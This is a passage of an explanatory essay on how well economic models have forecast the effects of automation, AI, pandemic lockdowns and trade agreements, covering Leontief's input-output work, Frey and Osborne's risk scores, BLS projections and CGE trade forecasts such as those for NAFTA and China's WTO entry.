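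Leontief's own forecasts were gloomier than his model. In 1982 and 1983, he compared workers with horses, which farmers got rid of once they had tractors, and thought it a "simple fact" that production would need fewer people. Looking back at these articles, the economics blog Conversable Economist notes that he wrote very little about new industries, and that unemployment didn't climb steadily as he feared, though inequality did increase. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo answer the comparison in *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018), arguing that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and more complex tasks. In the late nineteenth century, machines replaced stagecoaches and dock workers' manual labor, but railroads and factories needed engineers, machinists and conductors. This argument is conditional too, since employment holds up only if the economy keeps producing new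 tasks and people remain better at them. AI makes the second condition less secure than it was with computers.

An input-output table can't supply those tasks. The modeler would have to add rows for products nobody has invented and make up the inputs they require. A defender of the method can reasonably reply that Leontief and Duchin never claimed to describe the year 2000. They asked how computers alone would change the demand for labor if everything else went as assumed, and readers could inspect their assumptions. Hunt and Hunt disliked many of those assumptions but praised Leontief and Duchin for stating them, which BLS did less fully at the time.

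The defense works for the 8 to 12 percent figure, which is a difference between two scenarios. It is much weaker for the occupational figures, because readers will take a projection of 12.5 million managers in 1995 as a forecast. Hunt and Hunt feared that policymakers would do this. A conditional projection can inform decisions only if its conditions are plausible, and it was not plausible that technology would advance only in computing.

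The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, was more careful. In *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984), it distinguished an engineering approach, which assesses task by task what a machine can do, from an economic approach, which models how industries depend on one another. It found shortcomings in both and thought the data inadequate for a full model of how automation would affect suppliers and customers. It called technology a secondary influence on employment, "dwarfed" by changes in demand. It also saw Leontief and Duchin's study as a major advance, chiefly because it showed how many jobs the production of computers and other equipment could support. The office predicted only likely directions of change: more technicians and engineers, fewer operatives and laborers in manufacturing, and, correctly, no large rise in national unemployment before the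 end of the century.

### Do automation risk scores improve a forecast?

Later forecasters dropped the input-output table and kept only the engineering approach. In the best-known result, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford concluded in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning experts, they labeled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, and used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations.

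Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, tested Frey and Osborne's risk scores against changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018. Because Frey and Osborne presented the scores as technical potential and not as a forecast of employment, Coelli and Borland tested only whether occupations with higher scores grew more slowly than others.

They did, but the scores explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth. An older and simpler classification, which sorts jobs into four groups by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or cognitive, explained 8.2 percent. Routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew about 1 percent in five years, while the other three groups grew 11 to 12 percent. Adding the risk scores to this classification raised the share explained to 8.4 percent, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

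The result looks much the same over a longer period. ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from a think tank that favors rapid innovation, reports a correlation of 0.26 between risk and job loss from 2013 to 2021, so risk accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. Employment of insurance underwriters, among the occupations with the highest risk, rose 16.4 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest risk, fell 8.9 percent. Neither test covers the full two decades, and most of the spread of generative AI has come since 2021, so the risk scores could still prove more accurate.

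One problem is the labels. The experts marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although official descriptions of the job include interviewing staff and advising on financial systems. The headline figure also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Coelli and Borland calculate that 64 percent of jobs are at high risk if the cutoff is a probability of 0.5, and 31 percent if it is 0.9.

Demand also affects employment, and more accurate labels of automation risk wouldn't account for it. Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people at home, as at high risk of automation. Between 2013 and 2018, the number of these aides grew from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

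## Official job projections and pandemic forecasts

The official US job projections start from demand, which Frey and Osborne's scores leave out. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) kept using an input-output table when academic forecasters dropped theirs. Every year it publishes ten-year projections for about 300 industries and 800 occupations, and it later checks them, so its record is a better test than any single study from the 1980s. The COVID-19 lockdowns also tested input-output models, but over months instead of years.

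### From final demand to jobs

BLS first projects the labor force, using population forecasts and the share of each age, sex and ethnic group that has or wants a job. It enters the result in a model of the national economy licensed from S&P Global. The model always reaches full employment in the target year, and it projects GDP and the main categories of spending.

BLS then divides this spending among products such as air travel and dentistry. The resulting amounts are the final demands, f, in Leontief's equation. BLS uses two tables to convert these demands into industry output. The "use" table shows what each industry buys, and the "make" table shows which industries produce each product. BLS projects both tables to the target year, whereas the textbook method holds the recipes fixed. Its analysts also revise the tables where they expect an industry to buy a different mix of inputs.

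BLS then uses a regression to estimate the hours each industry needs, based on its output, its wages relative to the price of its product, and a time trend that carries past productivity growth forward. Finally, BLS divides each industry's employment among occupations.

Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, uses airlines as an example of that last step. In 2019, ticket agents made up 13.9 percent of the staff of scheduled airlines. If BLS expects an airline industry of 500,000 people to grow by 10 percent, and expects online booking to lower the ticket agents' share by two percentage points, it projects that the number of agents will fall from 69,500 to about 65,500 even though the industry grows.

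The two points go to other airline jobs because this step only divides up an industry's staff. If software replaced the agents, airlines would need fewer people in total, fares might fall, and the agents would look for work elsewhere. BLS can capture some of this by lowering its figure for the labor airlines need per unit of output and repeating the whole sequence. To do so, it needs an estimate of how much each industry's productivity will change.

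### The projections for 2014–24

In April 2026, BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* compared the agency's projections for 2024 with actual employment. It found that BLS had predicted the direction of change correctly for 11 of 16 major sectors (69 percent). BLS had expected utilities, information, manufacturing and the federal government to lose jobs, but all four grew. It had expected mining to grow, but mining shrank. Mining was the only sector that lost jobs, so a prediction of growth in every sector would have been right for 15 of the 16.

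The sizes of the errors are more informative. A minus sign in the table means that the projection was too low.

| Sector | Jobs in 2024 (millions) | Error of BLS projection | Error of naive benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfarm wage and salary jobs | 158.6 | −6.0% | −13.0% |
| Health care and social assistance | 22.5 | −3.0% | −3.6% |
| Professional and business services | 22.6 | −7.2% | −11.3% |
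| Retail trade | 15.5 | +3.8% | −6.1% |
| Construction | 8.2 | −15.6% | −57.5% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 6.7 | −28.2% | −30.7% |
| Federal government | 3.0 | −21.8% | −3.1% |
| Mining | 0.6 | +57.7% | +92.5% |

BLS beat the benchmark in 12 of the 16 sectors, but the benchmark was easy to beat. As BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* explains, it is a straight line through each sector's employment in the ten years before the base year, extended for another ten. The earlier decade included the recession of 2008–09. In construction, the line continues the decline from the housing crash and reaches 3.5 million jobs in 2024, less than half the actual number. BLS's growth rates imply that there were about 140 million jobs in 2014, so a forecast of no change would have missed the 2024 total by about 12 percent and still beaten the benchmark.

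BLS projected that employment would grow 0.6 percent a year, and it grew 1.3 percent. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* attributes the gap partly to the recovery from the 2007–09 recession and the expansion after the pandemic, whereas the projections assume steady GDP growth. Most of this error does not come from the input-output tables, because BLS derives total employment from its labor force projection and an assumption of full employment.

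The mix of jobs across sectors is a fairer test of the input-output tables. Raising every sector's projection by 6.3 percent corrects the total but leaves about 4.4 million jobs, or 2.8 percent of all jobs, in the wrong sector. After this correction, the projection for transportation and warehousing is still 24 percent too low, and the one for retail is too high. Both errors fit the growth of online shopping, which moves work from shops to warehouses and delivery vans. An input-output table can project this shift between industries, a second-order effect of a new technology, only if an analyst first enters the new pattern of purchases.

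For occupations, BLS compares its projections with a harder benchmark, which assumes that each occupation's share of all jobs stays the same. The absolute differences between projected and actual shares, summed over all detailed occupations, total 19.6 percentage points for the BLS projections and 21.1 for the benchmark. This sum counts each misplaced job twice, once in the occupation with too many jobs and once in the one with too few, so BLS put about 9.8 percent of jobs in the wrong occupation and the benchmark about 10.6 percent. BLS was closer for 475 occupations and the benchmark for 345.

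The BLS projections thus had about 7 percent less error than a forecast that assumed no change in occupational shares. Across the 22 broad occupational groups, more than half of the gain came from two trends that had begun long before 2014, the declines in office support and production work. BLS also projected the share of doctors, nurses and other health practitioners almost exactly, but most of that gain was offset by its error on health care support jobs, where assuming no change was much more accurate. BLS did worst on managers, as Leontief and Duchin had.

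Such a small gain matters because the predicted effects of AI on the mix of jobs are also small. In Lennox and Dixon's Australian model, AI moves less than 2 percent of the workforce between broad groups over two decades. The BLS projections put 4.8 percent of jobs in the wrong broad group after one decade, and generative AI played little part until the end of it. Even a perfect forecast of AI's effect would be hard to confirm from total employment in each group, since the ordinary projection error is more than twice as large as the predicted effect.

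### Evaluations from outside

Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, found that most of BLS's 1989 projections were about as accurate as naive extrapolation. The projections for single occupations were often badly wrong. BLS found that 87 of the 338 occupations it counted had grown at the pace it had described, on a scale from much faster than average to declining. Another 100 were one step away, and 12 were at the opposite end of the scale. Rosenthal (1999), who ran the program at BLS, judged in *The quality of BLS projections* that it had projected broad trends fairly accurately but that its accuracy had not improved over time.

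The economist Maxim Massenkoff, now at Anthropic, went back much further in *How predictable is job destruction?* (2025). BLS has published its Occupational Outlook for some 80 years, often with forecasts in words instead of numbers, so Massenkoff used a language model to make them comparable. The forecasts got the direction right about 70 percent of the time, according to a summary of *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of NPR's podcast The Indicator from Planet Money. Occupations in the top third of projected growth grew 57 percent over the next two decades, compared with 12 percent for those in the bottom third.

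Career counselors can use a ranking like that, but the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025) quotes Massenkoff's finding that the forecasts were "not that much better" than extending each occupation's growth over the previous decade. Jobs mostly disappear over decades, so the recent past is a good guide. The forecasts were less accurate about technology that had not arrived yet. In 1963, BLS expected airlines to need fewer extra workers because supersonic planes would carry more traffic.

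Atalay's results are more favorable to BLS. The projections made in 2010 explained 25.6 percent of the variation in how fast occupations' shares of employment grew up to 2019, and those made in 2000 explained 16.3 percent over the following decade. A forecast of unchanged shares would explain none. This is compatible with the 7 percent gain that BLS found, because Atalay fitted a line through the projections. The line fits just as well if every projected change is half the size it should be, while BLS's sum of errors increases.

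Atalay also found that Frey and Osborne's automation scores explained 18.5 percent of the variation on their own and added 8.3 percentage points to what the BLS projections explained. Coelli and Borland found only 2.4 percent for the same scores. Atalay used broader occupational groups, which average out much of the noise in single occupations, and a longer period. If the larger figure is right, BLS underestimated automation in the 2010s. Telemarketers are the clearest example. BLS projected that their number would grow 7 percent by 2020, but it fell by almost half.

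### AI in the projections for 2025–35

BLS assumes that productivity will grow at its historical pace over 2025–35. It explains that if AI made productivity grow faster than that by the same amount in every industry, its employment projections wouldn't change. Each worker would produce more and output would be higher, but because the projections assume full employment, the number of jobs would stay the same.

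Jobs would move between industries only if AI helped some more than others. The BLS method can account for such differences, but BLS has no data on them and considers guesses too speculative. As a result, the input-output stage, which could carry AI's effects from one industry to its customers and suppliers, captures very little of them. BLS adds that if technology advances much faster than before, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

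AI affects the projections mainly in the last step, when analysts change an occupation's share of an industry's staff. BLS made most of these adjustments in four areas: computer and mathematical jobs; arts, design and media; business, sales and office work; and legal services. It adjusts for a new technology only when there is convincing evidence of both the direction and the size of the effect. Some of the changes in the latest round continue or remove older ones.

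The resulting differences are modest. Anthropic compared the previous round of projections, for 2024–34, with coverage, its measure of how much of each occupation's work people already do with its AI assistant, Claude. For every 10 percentage points of additional coverage, projected growth over the decade was 0.6 points lower. At that rate, computer programmers, with 75 percent coverage, would grow about 4.5 points less than an occupation with none. Some of this gap could reflect older trends in office work. Anthropic found no relation between the projections and scores of what AI could do in theory.

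Alongside the 2025–35 projections, BLS published a table that puts 831 occupations into four categories of exposure to AI, from low to very high. The method, described in BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, combines five outside sources. Three rate how well AI's abilities match an occupation's work, and two record what people do with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot. BLS ranks the occupations within each source, takes each occupation's median rank for each of the two types of source, and uses a clustering algorithm to form the four categories.

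According to BLS, the categories do not forecast employment or wages, and they do not estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI, how many workers it will replace, or how much productivity will rise. They also don't separate automation from augmentation. The theoretical ratings describe AI as of mid-2023 or earlier, and the usage data may overrepresent early adopters. All five sources treat an occupation as a bundle of independent tasks, so they miss cases in which one task that AI can't do delays the rest.

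The greatest difficulty in using the categories for an input-output calculation is that they are relative. If AI's abilities doubled in every occupation, the ranks would stay the same. A modeler needs the percentage by which labor per unit of output will fall, which can't be calculated from a rank.

The ranks may also be wrong. The labor economist Gad Levanon compared two of the theoretical sources with US employment data up to 2025. Clerical and sales jobs had fallen sharply, while growth in much managerial and professional employment had sped up, although many professionals have exposure scores at least as high as those of clerks. Occupations rated as more exposed in one index tended to grow faster (a correlation of +0.28). A few years of data cannot settle what AI will do to lawyers and analysts, but they are a reason for BLS to keep the categories out of its calculations for now.

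### Forecasting the lockdowns

In the spring of 2020, governments closed whole industries within days. Economists knew roughly which ones, so they could take the direct shock as given and use models only to estimate its consequences.

*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) describes the most successful of these attempts, a model of the British economy with 55 industries linked by a 2014 input-output table. On each simulated day, firms hire or dismiss workers, order inputs, and produce what their staff and stocks allow. Firms that can't meet all their orders fill the same share of each customer's order, and workers who lose pay spend less.

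Under Leontief's assumption of fixed recipes, closing restaurants would stop steel production, because steelmakers buy restaurant meals for canteens and entertaining clients. To avoid such results, Pichler and colleagues had industry analysts rate whether each industry could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs. In their model, only a shortage of inputs rated critical holds production back.

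*Production networks and epidemic spreading*, published on 21 May 2020, forecast that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent below its level at the end of 2019. Official figures, which did not yet exist, later showed a fall of 22.1 percent. The paper noted that most other forecasters were less pessimistic. Their median forecast was a fall of 16.6 percent, though the Bank of England expected 30 percent.

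The industry forecasts were much less accurate than the forecast of total output. When total output was down by roughly a quarter, the industry forecasts missed by 14 percentage points on average, and by about 12 in a version improved with hindsight. Car production fell to about 20 percent of its previous level, while the model's forecast was 63 percent. Air transport fell to 3 percent, while the forecast was about 50. The forecast of total output was close partly because errors in different industries canceled out.

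But the model got some second-order effects right, and these came from the links between industries. Public administration and scientific and technical services other than research both had very small direct shocks. The scientific and technical services lost a quarter of their output because their business customers cut orders, while public administration lost almost nothing because it sells to the government. Makers of cement, lime and plaster recovered in June along with construction, which buys nearly half of what they produce.

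Pichler and colleagues then asked how much of their success was luck. They ran 30 versions of the model, combining six estimates of the direct shock with five assumptions about recipes. In all but two extreme cases, the error in total output ranged from about −10 to +10 percentage points. The estimate of the shock usually mattered more than the recipes. The most accurate shock estimate had not been designed for Britain, and it worked because it happened to include factories that closed voluntarily. With strict Leontief recipes and the two most severe shocks, the model predicted that the economy would shrink by half.

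*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) uses an input-output table to simulate a small economy of about 2,000 workers, in which firms open where they see unmet demand and close when they run out of money. The tables come from FIGARO, which covers 46 countries in a common format. For Austria, the model's one-year-ahead forecasts of GDP growth missed by an average of 0.42 percentage points in five years that Jaraiz classes as normal, which is as accurate as professional forecasters. Over all nine years from 2011 to 2019, they missed by an average of 1.22 points, while a constant guess of 2 percent would have missed by less than 1 point. The model overestimated German growth by an average of 3.7 points a year.

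Jaraiz simulated the pandemic in Austria by entering the lockdowns and reopenings as they had happened over 19 months, so the result is not a forecast. The model's GDP fell 4.6 percent in the first year and rose 13.5 percent in the second, while Austria's actual GDP fell 6.6 percent and then rose 4.6 percent. After two years, the simulated economy was about 7 percent larger than before the pandemic and the real one about 1 percent smaller. In the model, new firms fill every gap as soon as restrictions end, whereas real firms faced broken supply chains, uncertain customers, and delays in finding staff.

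### From lockdowns to AI

The British result shows that an input-output table can be used to predict how a known shock spreads through an economy, with useful accuracy for about three months. Pichler and colleagues stopped their simulation at the end of June 2020, partly because their ratings of which inputs are critical hold only for a short time. For example, a steelmaker can do without consultants for a quarter but probably not for three years.

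Unlike a lockdown, AI changes how firms produce their output, and firms adopt it for that reason. An accounting firm that reopened in June 2020, for example, did its audits much as it had in February. The size of the direct shock is also much less certain for AI. Closures were public, and economists could estimate from job descriptions who was able to work at home. The equivalent figure for AI is the fall in labor per unit of output in each industry, which BLS says it has no data to estimate.

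The effects of lockdowns also spread through shortages and canceled orders, which a model with fixed recipes handles well. If a supplier of a critical input closes, its customers have to stop. But when AI makes accounting abundant, a builder with fixed recipes doesn't build more houses, because each house still needs the same amount of accounting. Cheaper accounting helps the builder only by lowering its costs, and the British model tracks quantities, not prices. The model was also tested on output rather than employment, which fell much less because the government subsidized wages.

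Jaraiz's model lets prices and wages adjust, but the mechanism behind its second-year error would also distort a forecast of AI's effects. If AI displaced many workers, the model would have new firms hire them much too quickly.

The record of pandemic forecasts is most relevant to equipment orders. When a company announces a data center, its cost is roughly known, the mix of chips, concrete and electrical gear changes little within a year, and suppliers either have the capacity to fill the orders or don't. A model like the British one could plausibly forecast the next few quarters of work for cable makers and electricians. It would not help predict how many bookkeepers the data center eventually replaces.

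## How trade forecasts compared with what happened

Trade agreements provide the best-documented tests of computable general equilibrium (CGE) models. Tariff cuts have published sizes and dates, customs offices record trade by product, and governments often ask for a forecast before they sign, so economists can compare what a model predicted for each industry with what happened. The models have mostly done badly, though they have done better in some tests, and economists disagree about what counts as a fair test.

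### Three forecasts of NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994. Together with an earlier agreement between the United States and Canada, it cut the average tariff among those two countries and Mexico from almost 9 percent in 1989 to near zero. Policymakers relied mainly on CGE models to predict NAFTA's effects.

Timothy Kehoe, a University of Minnesota economist who builds applied general equilibrium models, checked three of the best-known models of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (2003). Brown, Deardorff and Stern modeled the United States, Canada and Mexico, while Cox and Harris focused on Canada and Sobarzo on Mexico. They all calibrated their models to the economy before NAFTA, removed the trade barriers and solved for the new equilibrium.

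Kehoe found that the models "drastically underestimated" NAFTA's effect on trade and missed much of the difference between industries. Brown, Deardorff and Stern, for example, predicted that US imports would grow 2.3 percent relative to GDP. They grew 46.2 percent between 1989 and 2008, according to *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models* (Fox, Shikher and Tsigas, 2015).

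Kehoe's 2014 keynote, *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, compares Sobarzo's forecasts for Mexico with the country's imports from its two partners between 1989 and 2009. Sobarzo predicted that imports would fall, relative to Mexican GDP, in 9 of 21 industries, but they fell only in petroleum. He got the direction right for 13 industries, fewer than the 20 he would have got right by guessing that imports would grow in every industry.

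Kehoe scored the forecasts by their correlation with actual changes, giving more weight to industries with more trade. A score of 1 means predicted and actual changes line up perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Sobarzo's forecasts scored −0.12. Kehoe said that the forecasts presented at a 1992 US International Trade Commission conference had an average score of about zero.

Forecasts for whole economies fared better. Patrick and Timothy Kehoe compared four teams' results in *Capturing NAFTA's Impact with Applied General Equilibrium Models* (1995). The models showed gains in economic welfare worth 2 to 5 percent of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1 percent for the United States and nothing for Canada. Fox and colleagues report that later studies generally agree with the forecasters that NAFTA had little effect on employment, prices and welfare. The agreement on employment is weak evidence for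 the models, because at least one, by Brown, Deardorff and Stern, assumed that total employment would not change.

### Products that had hardly been traded

One likely reason for the errors lies in how the models treat imports. Under the Armington assumption, the modeler sets the shares of imported and domestic versions of a product from base-year spending. When a tariff falls, imports grow according to

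new ratio of imports to domestic purchases ÷ old ratio = (old import price ÷ new import price)^σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and domestic prices stay the same. With an elasticity of 7, removing a 5 percent tariff raises the ratio by 41 percent, whether the country imports a thousand dollars' worth or a billion. If it imported none in the base year, it still imports none.

Actual trade grew differently from the forecasts. Kehoe and Kim Ruhl studied 1,900 pairs of countries over 25 years and found that trade agreements gave the biggest boost to products that the countries had traded little or not at all. Of the 1,855 products Canada sold Mexico, according to Kehoe, the 1,326 least traded made up a tenth of the total value, the same share as the top six. Growth among little-traded products is very uneven. Among Mexico's metal products, trade in scissors and blades rose 175 percent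 and trade in miscellaneous nickel articles rose 1,807 percent, both from low starting levels.

Little-traded products accounted for only 10 percent of the growth in trade within NAFTA and 26 percent of the growth in US trade with Chile, China and South Korea. They still help forecasters because some industries have many of them and others have few.

Kehoe and his coauthors turned this into a simple rule that an industry's trade will grow faster after an agreement if little-traded products made up a larger share of its exports beforehand. The table compares the rule with Sobarzo's model for some of the 21 industries.

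| Mexican imports from the US and Canada | Actual change, 1989–2009 (%) | Sobarzo's model (%) | Little-traded products rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | +575.5 | −11.6 | +340.5 |
| Chemicals | +218.5 | −2.7 | +115.9 |
| Food | +128.8 | −5.0 | +94.7 |
| Nonelectrical machinery | +115.8 | +20.7 | +76.9 |
| Metal products | +94.8 | +9.5 | +90.9 |
| Leather | +60.0 | −0.4 | +245.5 |
| Wood | +2.9 | +11.7 | +65.6 |
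| Petroleum | −71.2 | −6.8 | +68.1 |
| Correlation, all 21 industries | | −0.12 | 0.47 |

The rule also made large errors, especially for leather and petroleum. Kehoe and his coauthors devised it after NAFTA, with the benefit of hindsight, so later agreements are a better test of it.

### Four newer agreements

Economists have improved their data and elasticity estimates since 1992, so the old failures might not apply to current models. Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach (2017), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, tested this with the standard model of the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), which many governments and international organizations use. They set the tariffs between each pair of partners to zero in a 2004 version of the world economy, then compared the predicted growth of each industry's exports with actual growth from 2002 to 2015. They left out US petroleum exports to Chile, which fracking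 had increased, and Australian beef exports to the United States, which mad cow disease had affected.

| Exports | Average tariff in 2002 (%) | Correlation, GTAP model | Correlation, little-traded products rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US to Australia | 4.47 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Australia to US | 3.86 | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| US to Chile | 6.98 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Chile to US | 2.83 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| China to Chile | 7.00 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
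| Chile to China | 11.68 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| China to New Zealand | 4.06 | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| New Zealand to China | 11.72 | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| Average | 6.58 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The GTAP model did not help predict which industries would grow most. The rule, a naive benchmark that ignores tariffs, production costs and the links between industries, did better for all eight trade flows.

In the first version of the paper, from 2016, Kehoe and colleagues also tested a newer kind of model, which Caliendo and Parro published in 2015. It has a more modern theory of trade and separate elasticities for each industry. The correlations between its predictions and actual trade after NAFTA ranged from 0.54 for US exports to Mexico to −0.68 for Mexican exports to Canada, and averaged −0.01.

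Input-output links did not improve the forecasts of exports by industry. When the model included only NAFTA's tariff cuts, the average correlation between forecasts and outcomes was −0.06 with the links and −0.05 without them. This is one of the few direct tests of whether such links improve a CGE forecast, and Kehoe and colleagues call the result "disturbing". The test covers only exports, so the links could still help forecast costs or jobs in industries that buy the imported goods.

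Kehoe and colleagues consider three explanations for the models' poor record. The models' structure could be wrong, but they doubt this because similar models have worked for tax reforms. The modelers could be using the wrong shock, since trade agreements also lower trading costs other than tariffs, by amounts nobody knows in advance. Or the elasticities could be wrong. Early modelers often used what the paper calls "reasonable guesses", and later estimates still assume that an industry responds equally strongly in every pair of countries.

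### Kinder results from Spain and North America

The tax reform that made Kehoe and colleagues optimistic took place in Spain in 1986. Kehoe had helped build a model that predicted its effects on each industry's output and prices. Kehoe, Polo and Sancho later compared the predictions with the data and found that the model had done well. The match improved when they added a worldwide fall in oil prices and a drought that hurt Spanish farms. Nobody could have entered those events in advance, so the improved match supports the model's structure more than its use for forecasting.

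Fox and colleagues at the USITC got a different result for NAFTA when they ran a recent GTAP model on 1992 data, as if it had been available before the agreement. Across 32 combinations of industry and trading partners, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with actual changes. The correlation was 0.31 for an older forecast by Brown, Deardorff and Stern, and 0.95 for a newer model in which individual producers differ in productivity.

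Fox and colleagues' results differ from the near-zero results of Kehoe and colleagues partly because they use a different measure. Fox and colleagues look at each partner's share of a country's imports, such as Mexico's share of US textile imports. If Americans buy proportionally more textiles from every foreign country, that share doesn't change, so the measure excludes much of the growth unrelated to NAFTA. Fox and colleagues also use only eight broad manufacturing industries and leave out trade between Canada and Mexico, which is about 1 percent of NAFTA trade and which every model got badly wrong.

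The measure can't explain everything, because the forecast by Brown, Deardorff and Stern scored poorly on it too. Some of the gain probably came from hindsight, because Fox and colleagues removed quotas and other non-tariff barriers using estimates from 1999 to 2001, after NAFTA had begun. Their study is also a preliminary draft.

Even a model that ranks industries well can be far off on size, as their figures for each country's total trade show.

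| Growth relative to GDP, 1989–2008 (%) | Actual | Brown, Deardorff and Stern | GTAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian exports | 66.7 | 4.3 | 23.6 |
| Canadian imports | 58.2 | 4.2 | 16.9 |
| Mexican exports | 120.3 | 50.8 | 79.4 |
| Mexican imports | 64.2 | 34.0 | 42.2 |
| US exports | 39.2 | 2.9 | 11.0 |
| US imports | 46.2 | 2.3 | 7.7 |

The GTAP model predicted between a sixth and two thirds of the actual growth. The choice of elasticity has a large effect on the size of the predicted growth but little effect on the ranking. Mexico's share of US textile imports rose 292 percent, which the model matches if every elasticity is 8. If every elasticity is 3, it predicts a rise of 70 percent, yet the overall correlation only falls from 0.90 to 0.83. With an elasticity of 8, however, the model also predicts that Canada's share of US textile imports would rise 190 percent, about twice the actual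 rise.

### Separating a policy from everything else

Nearly all these tests compare a prediction about one policy with changes that had many causes. Mexico's imports grew after 1989 because of NAFTA, and also because of economic growth, new technology and cheaper shipping. The crudest comparisons ignore the other causes. *Why Economic Forecasts of the Effects of Trade Action Are Consistently Wrong*, published by CPA, a group that campaigns for tariffs, calls one forecast "directionally wrong" because the United States added 2.68 million jobs in 2018. The economy might have added more or fewer jobs without the tariffs.

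Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, argue that comparing trade forecasts with what happened tests both whether the model gets the policy's effect right and whether it can forecast the economy. A model may get the policy's effect right and still forecast the economy poorly if other events matter more.

For example, suppose that a country cuts its tariffs on two of four goods, and that this raises imports of those two by 10 percent. Over the same years, other events raise or lower the imports of each good by 25 percentage points. A model that predicts the effect of the tariff cut perfectly then has this record:

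| Good | Predicted effect of tariff cut | Effect of other events | Actual change | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes (tariff cut) | +10 | +25 | +35 | +25 |
| Toys (tariff cut) | +10 | −25 | −15 | −25 |
| Paper | 0 | +25 | +25 | +25 |
| Glass | 0 | −25 | −25 | −25 |

The correlation between predicted and actual changes is only 0.2, even though the model is exactly right about the policy. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so it would still be 0.2 if the model had predicted 30 percent instead of 10 for shoes and toys, a threefold error.

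The test of Adão and colleagues uses the last column of the table. If a model is right about the policy, whatever it fails to explain must come from other events. As long as those events are unrelated to which tariffs changed, the unexplained part should also be unrelated to the tariff changes. In the table, it averages zero for goods with and without a tariff cut. If the model had predicted 30 percent, the average would be −20 for goods with a cut and zero for the others, which would reveal the error. With only four goods, a result like this could easily happen by chance, so the method needs many tariff changes.

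A tariff on one good also affects the prices of others, and there are too many of these indirect effects to estimate one by one. Adão and colleagues therefore combine the tariff changes using weights from the model being tested. This lets them check the model's predictions of both direct and indirect effects, which a simple comparison of taxed and untaxed goods can't do.

They applied the test to the US-China trade war, using a model that Fajgelbaum and colleagues published in 2020. The model predicts how the tariffs changed US export prices, import prices and tariff revenue, and uses these changes to calculate the effect on US welfare. The test did not reject the model's overall prediction, and the estimated error in the welfare effect was small. It rejected versions of the model with other values for some key parameters, which shows that it could detect some errors. It also rejected the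 original model's predictions for some outcomes taken separately.

This is the best result for a CGE-type model in a test designed to isolate the policy. But Fajgelbaum and colleagues had estimated their elasticities from the same tariff changes, which gave the model an advantage that Adão and colleagues tried to reduce. The test also covered prices and tariff revenue, so it doesn't show whether the model could predict jobs.

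Kehoe and colleagues' correlations show that the GTAP model was a poor guide to which industries would grow, but they don't prove that it was wrong about the effects of trade agreements. The success of the little-traded products rule is similarly ambiguous, because such products also grow quickly when an economy expands without any agreement.

### China's entry into the World Trade Organization

The most consequential forecast concerned China's entry into the WTO in 2001. The USITC's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999), requested by the US Trade Representative, used a CGE model of 14 regions and 40 industries. It estimated that China's proposed tariff cuts would raise US imports from China by 5.2 percent, or by 6.9 percent ($4.4 billion) if trade also made China's economy grow faster. US exports to China would rise by 9 to 10 percent, while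 US GDP and wages would change by less than 0.05 percent.

According to the Census Bureau, US imports from China rose from $71 billion in 1998 to $321 billion in 2007, and exports to China from $14 billion to $63 billion. US manufacturing employment fell from 17.3 million in 2000 to 13.9 million in 2007, and later studies attribute part of that decline to Chinese imports.

The Commission's model estimated only how China's tariff cuts would have changed the 1998 economy, and the Commission warned that the result "cannot be viewed as a projection into the future". The estimate left out China's own industrial growth, for example, much of which would have happened without the tariff cuts. It may have been reasonable as a conditional projection, but anyone who took it as a guide to the next decade of trade with China would have been badly misled.

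But some of what the model left out was part of joining the WTO. The Commission lacked the data to estimate the effect of removing most of China's quotas, licenses and other non-tariff barriers. When it included barriers on 25 products, which covered 30 percent of China's imports, alongside a 50 percent tariff cut, the estimated effect on US GDP roughly doubled. US tariffs on Chinese goods didn't have to change, so the Commission modeled no change in them. However, Congress had been able to withdraw the low tariffs every year until it made them permanent around the time of accession. A model that includes only tariff rates can't capture the effect of removing that risk.

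The Commission ranked the industries more accurately than it estimated the size of their losses. It predicted the largest losses of US output in footwear and leather (1.9 percent) and clothing (1.2 percent). Both industries shrank sharply, and employment in clothing factories fell by more than half between 2000 and 2007. The Commission predicted a loss of only 0.1 percent for electronic equipment. Employment in computer and electronics factories fell by about 30 percent over the same period, although the collapse of the technology boom and automation caused some of that decline.

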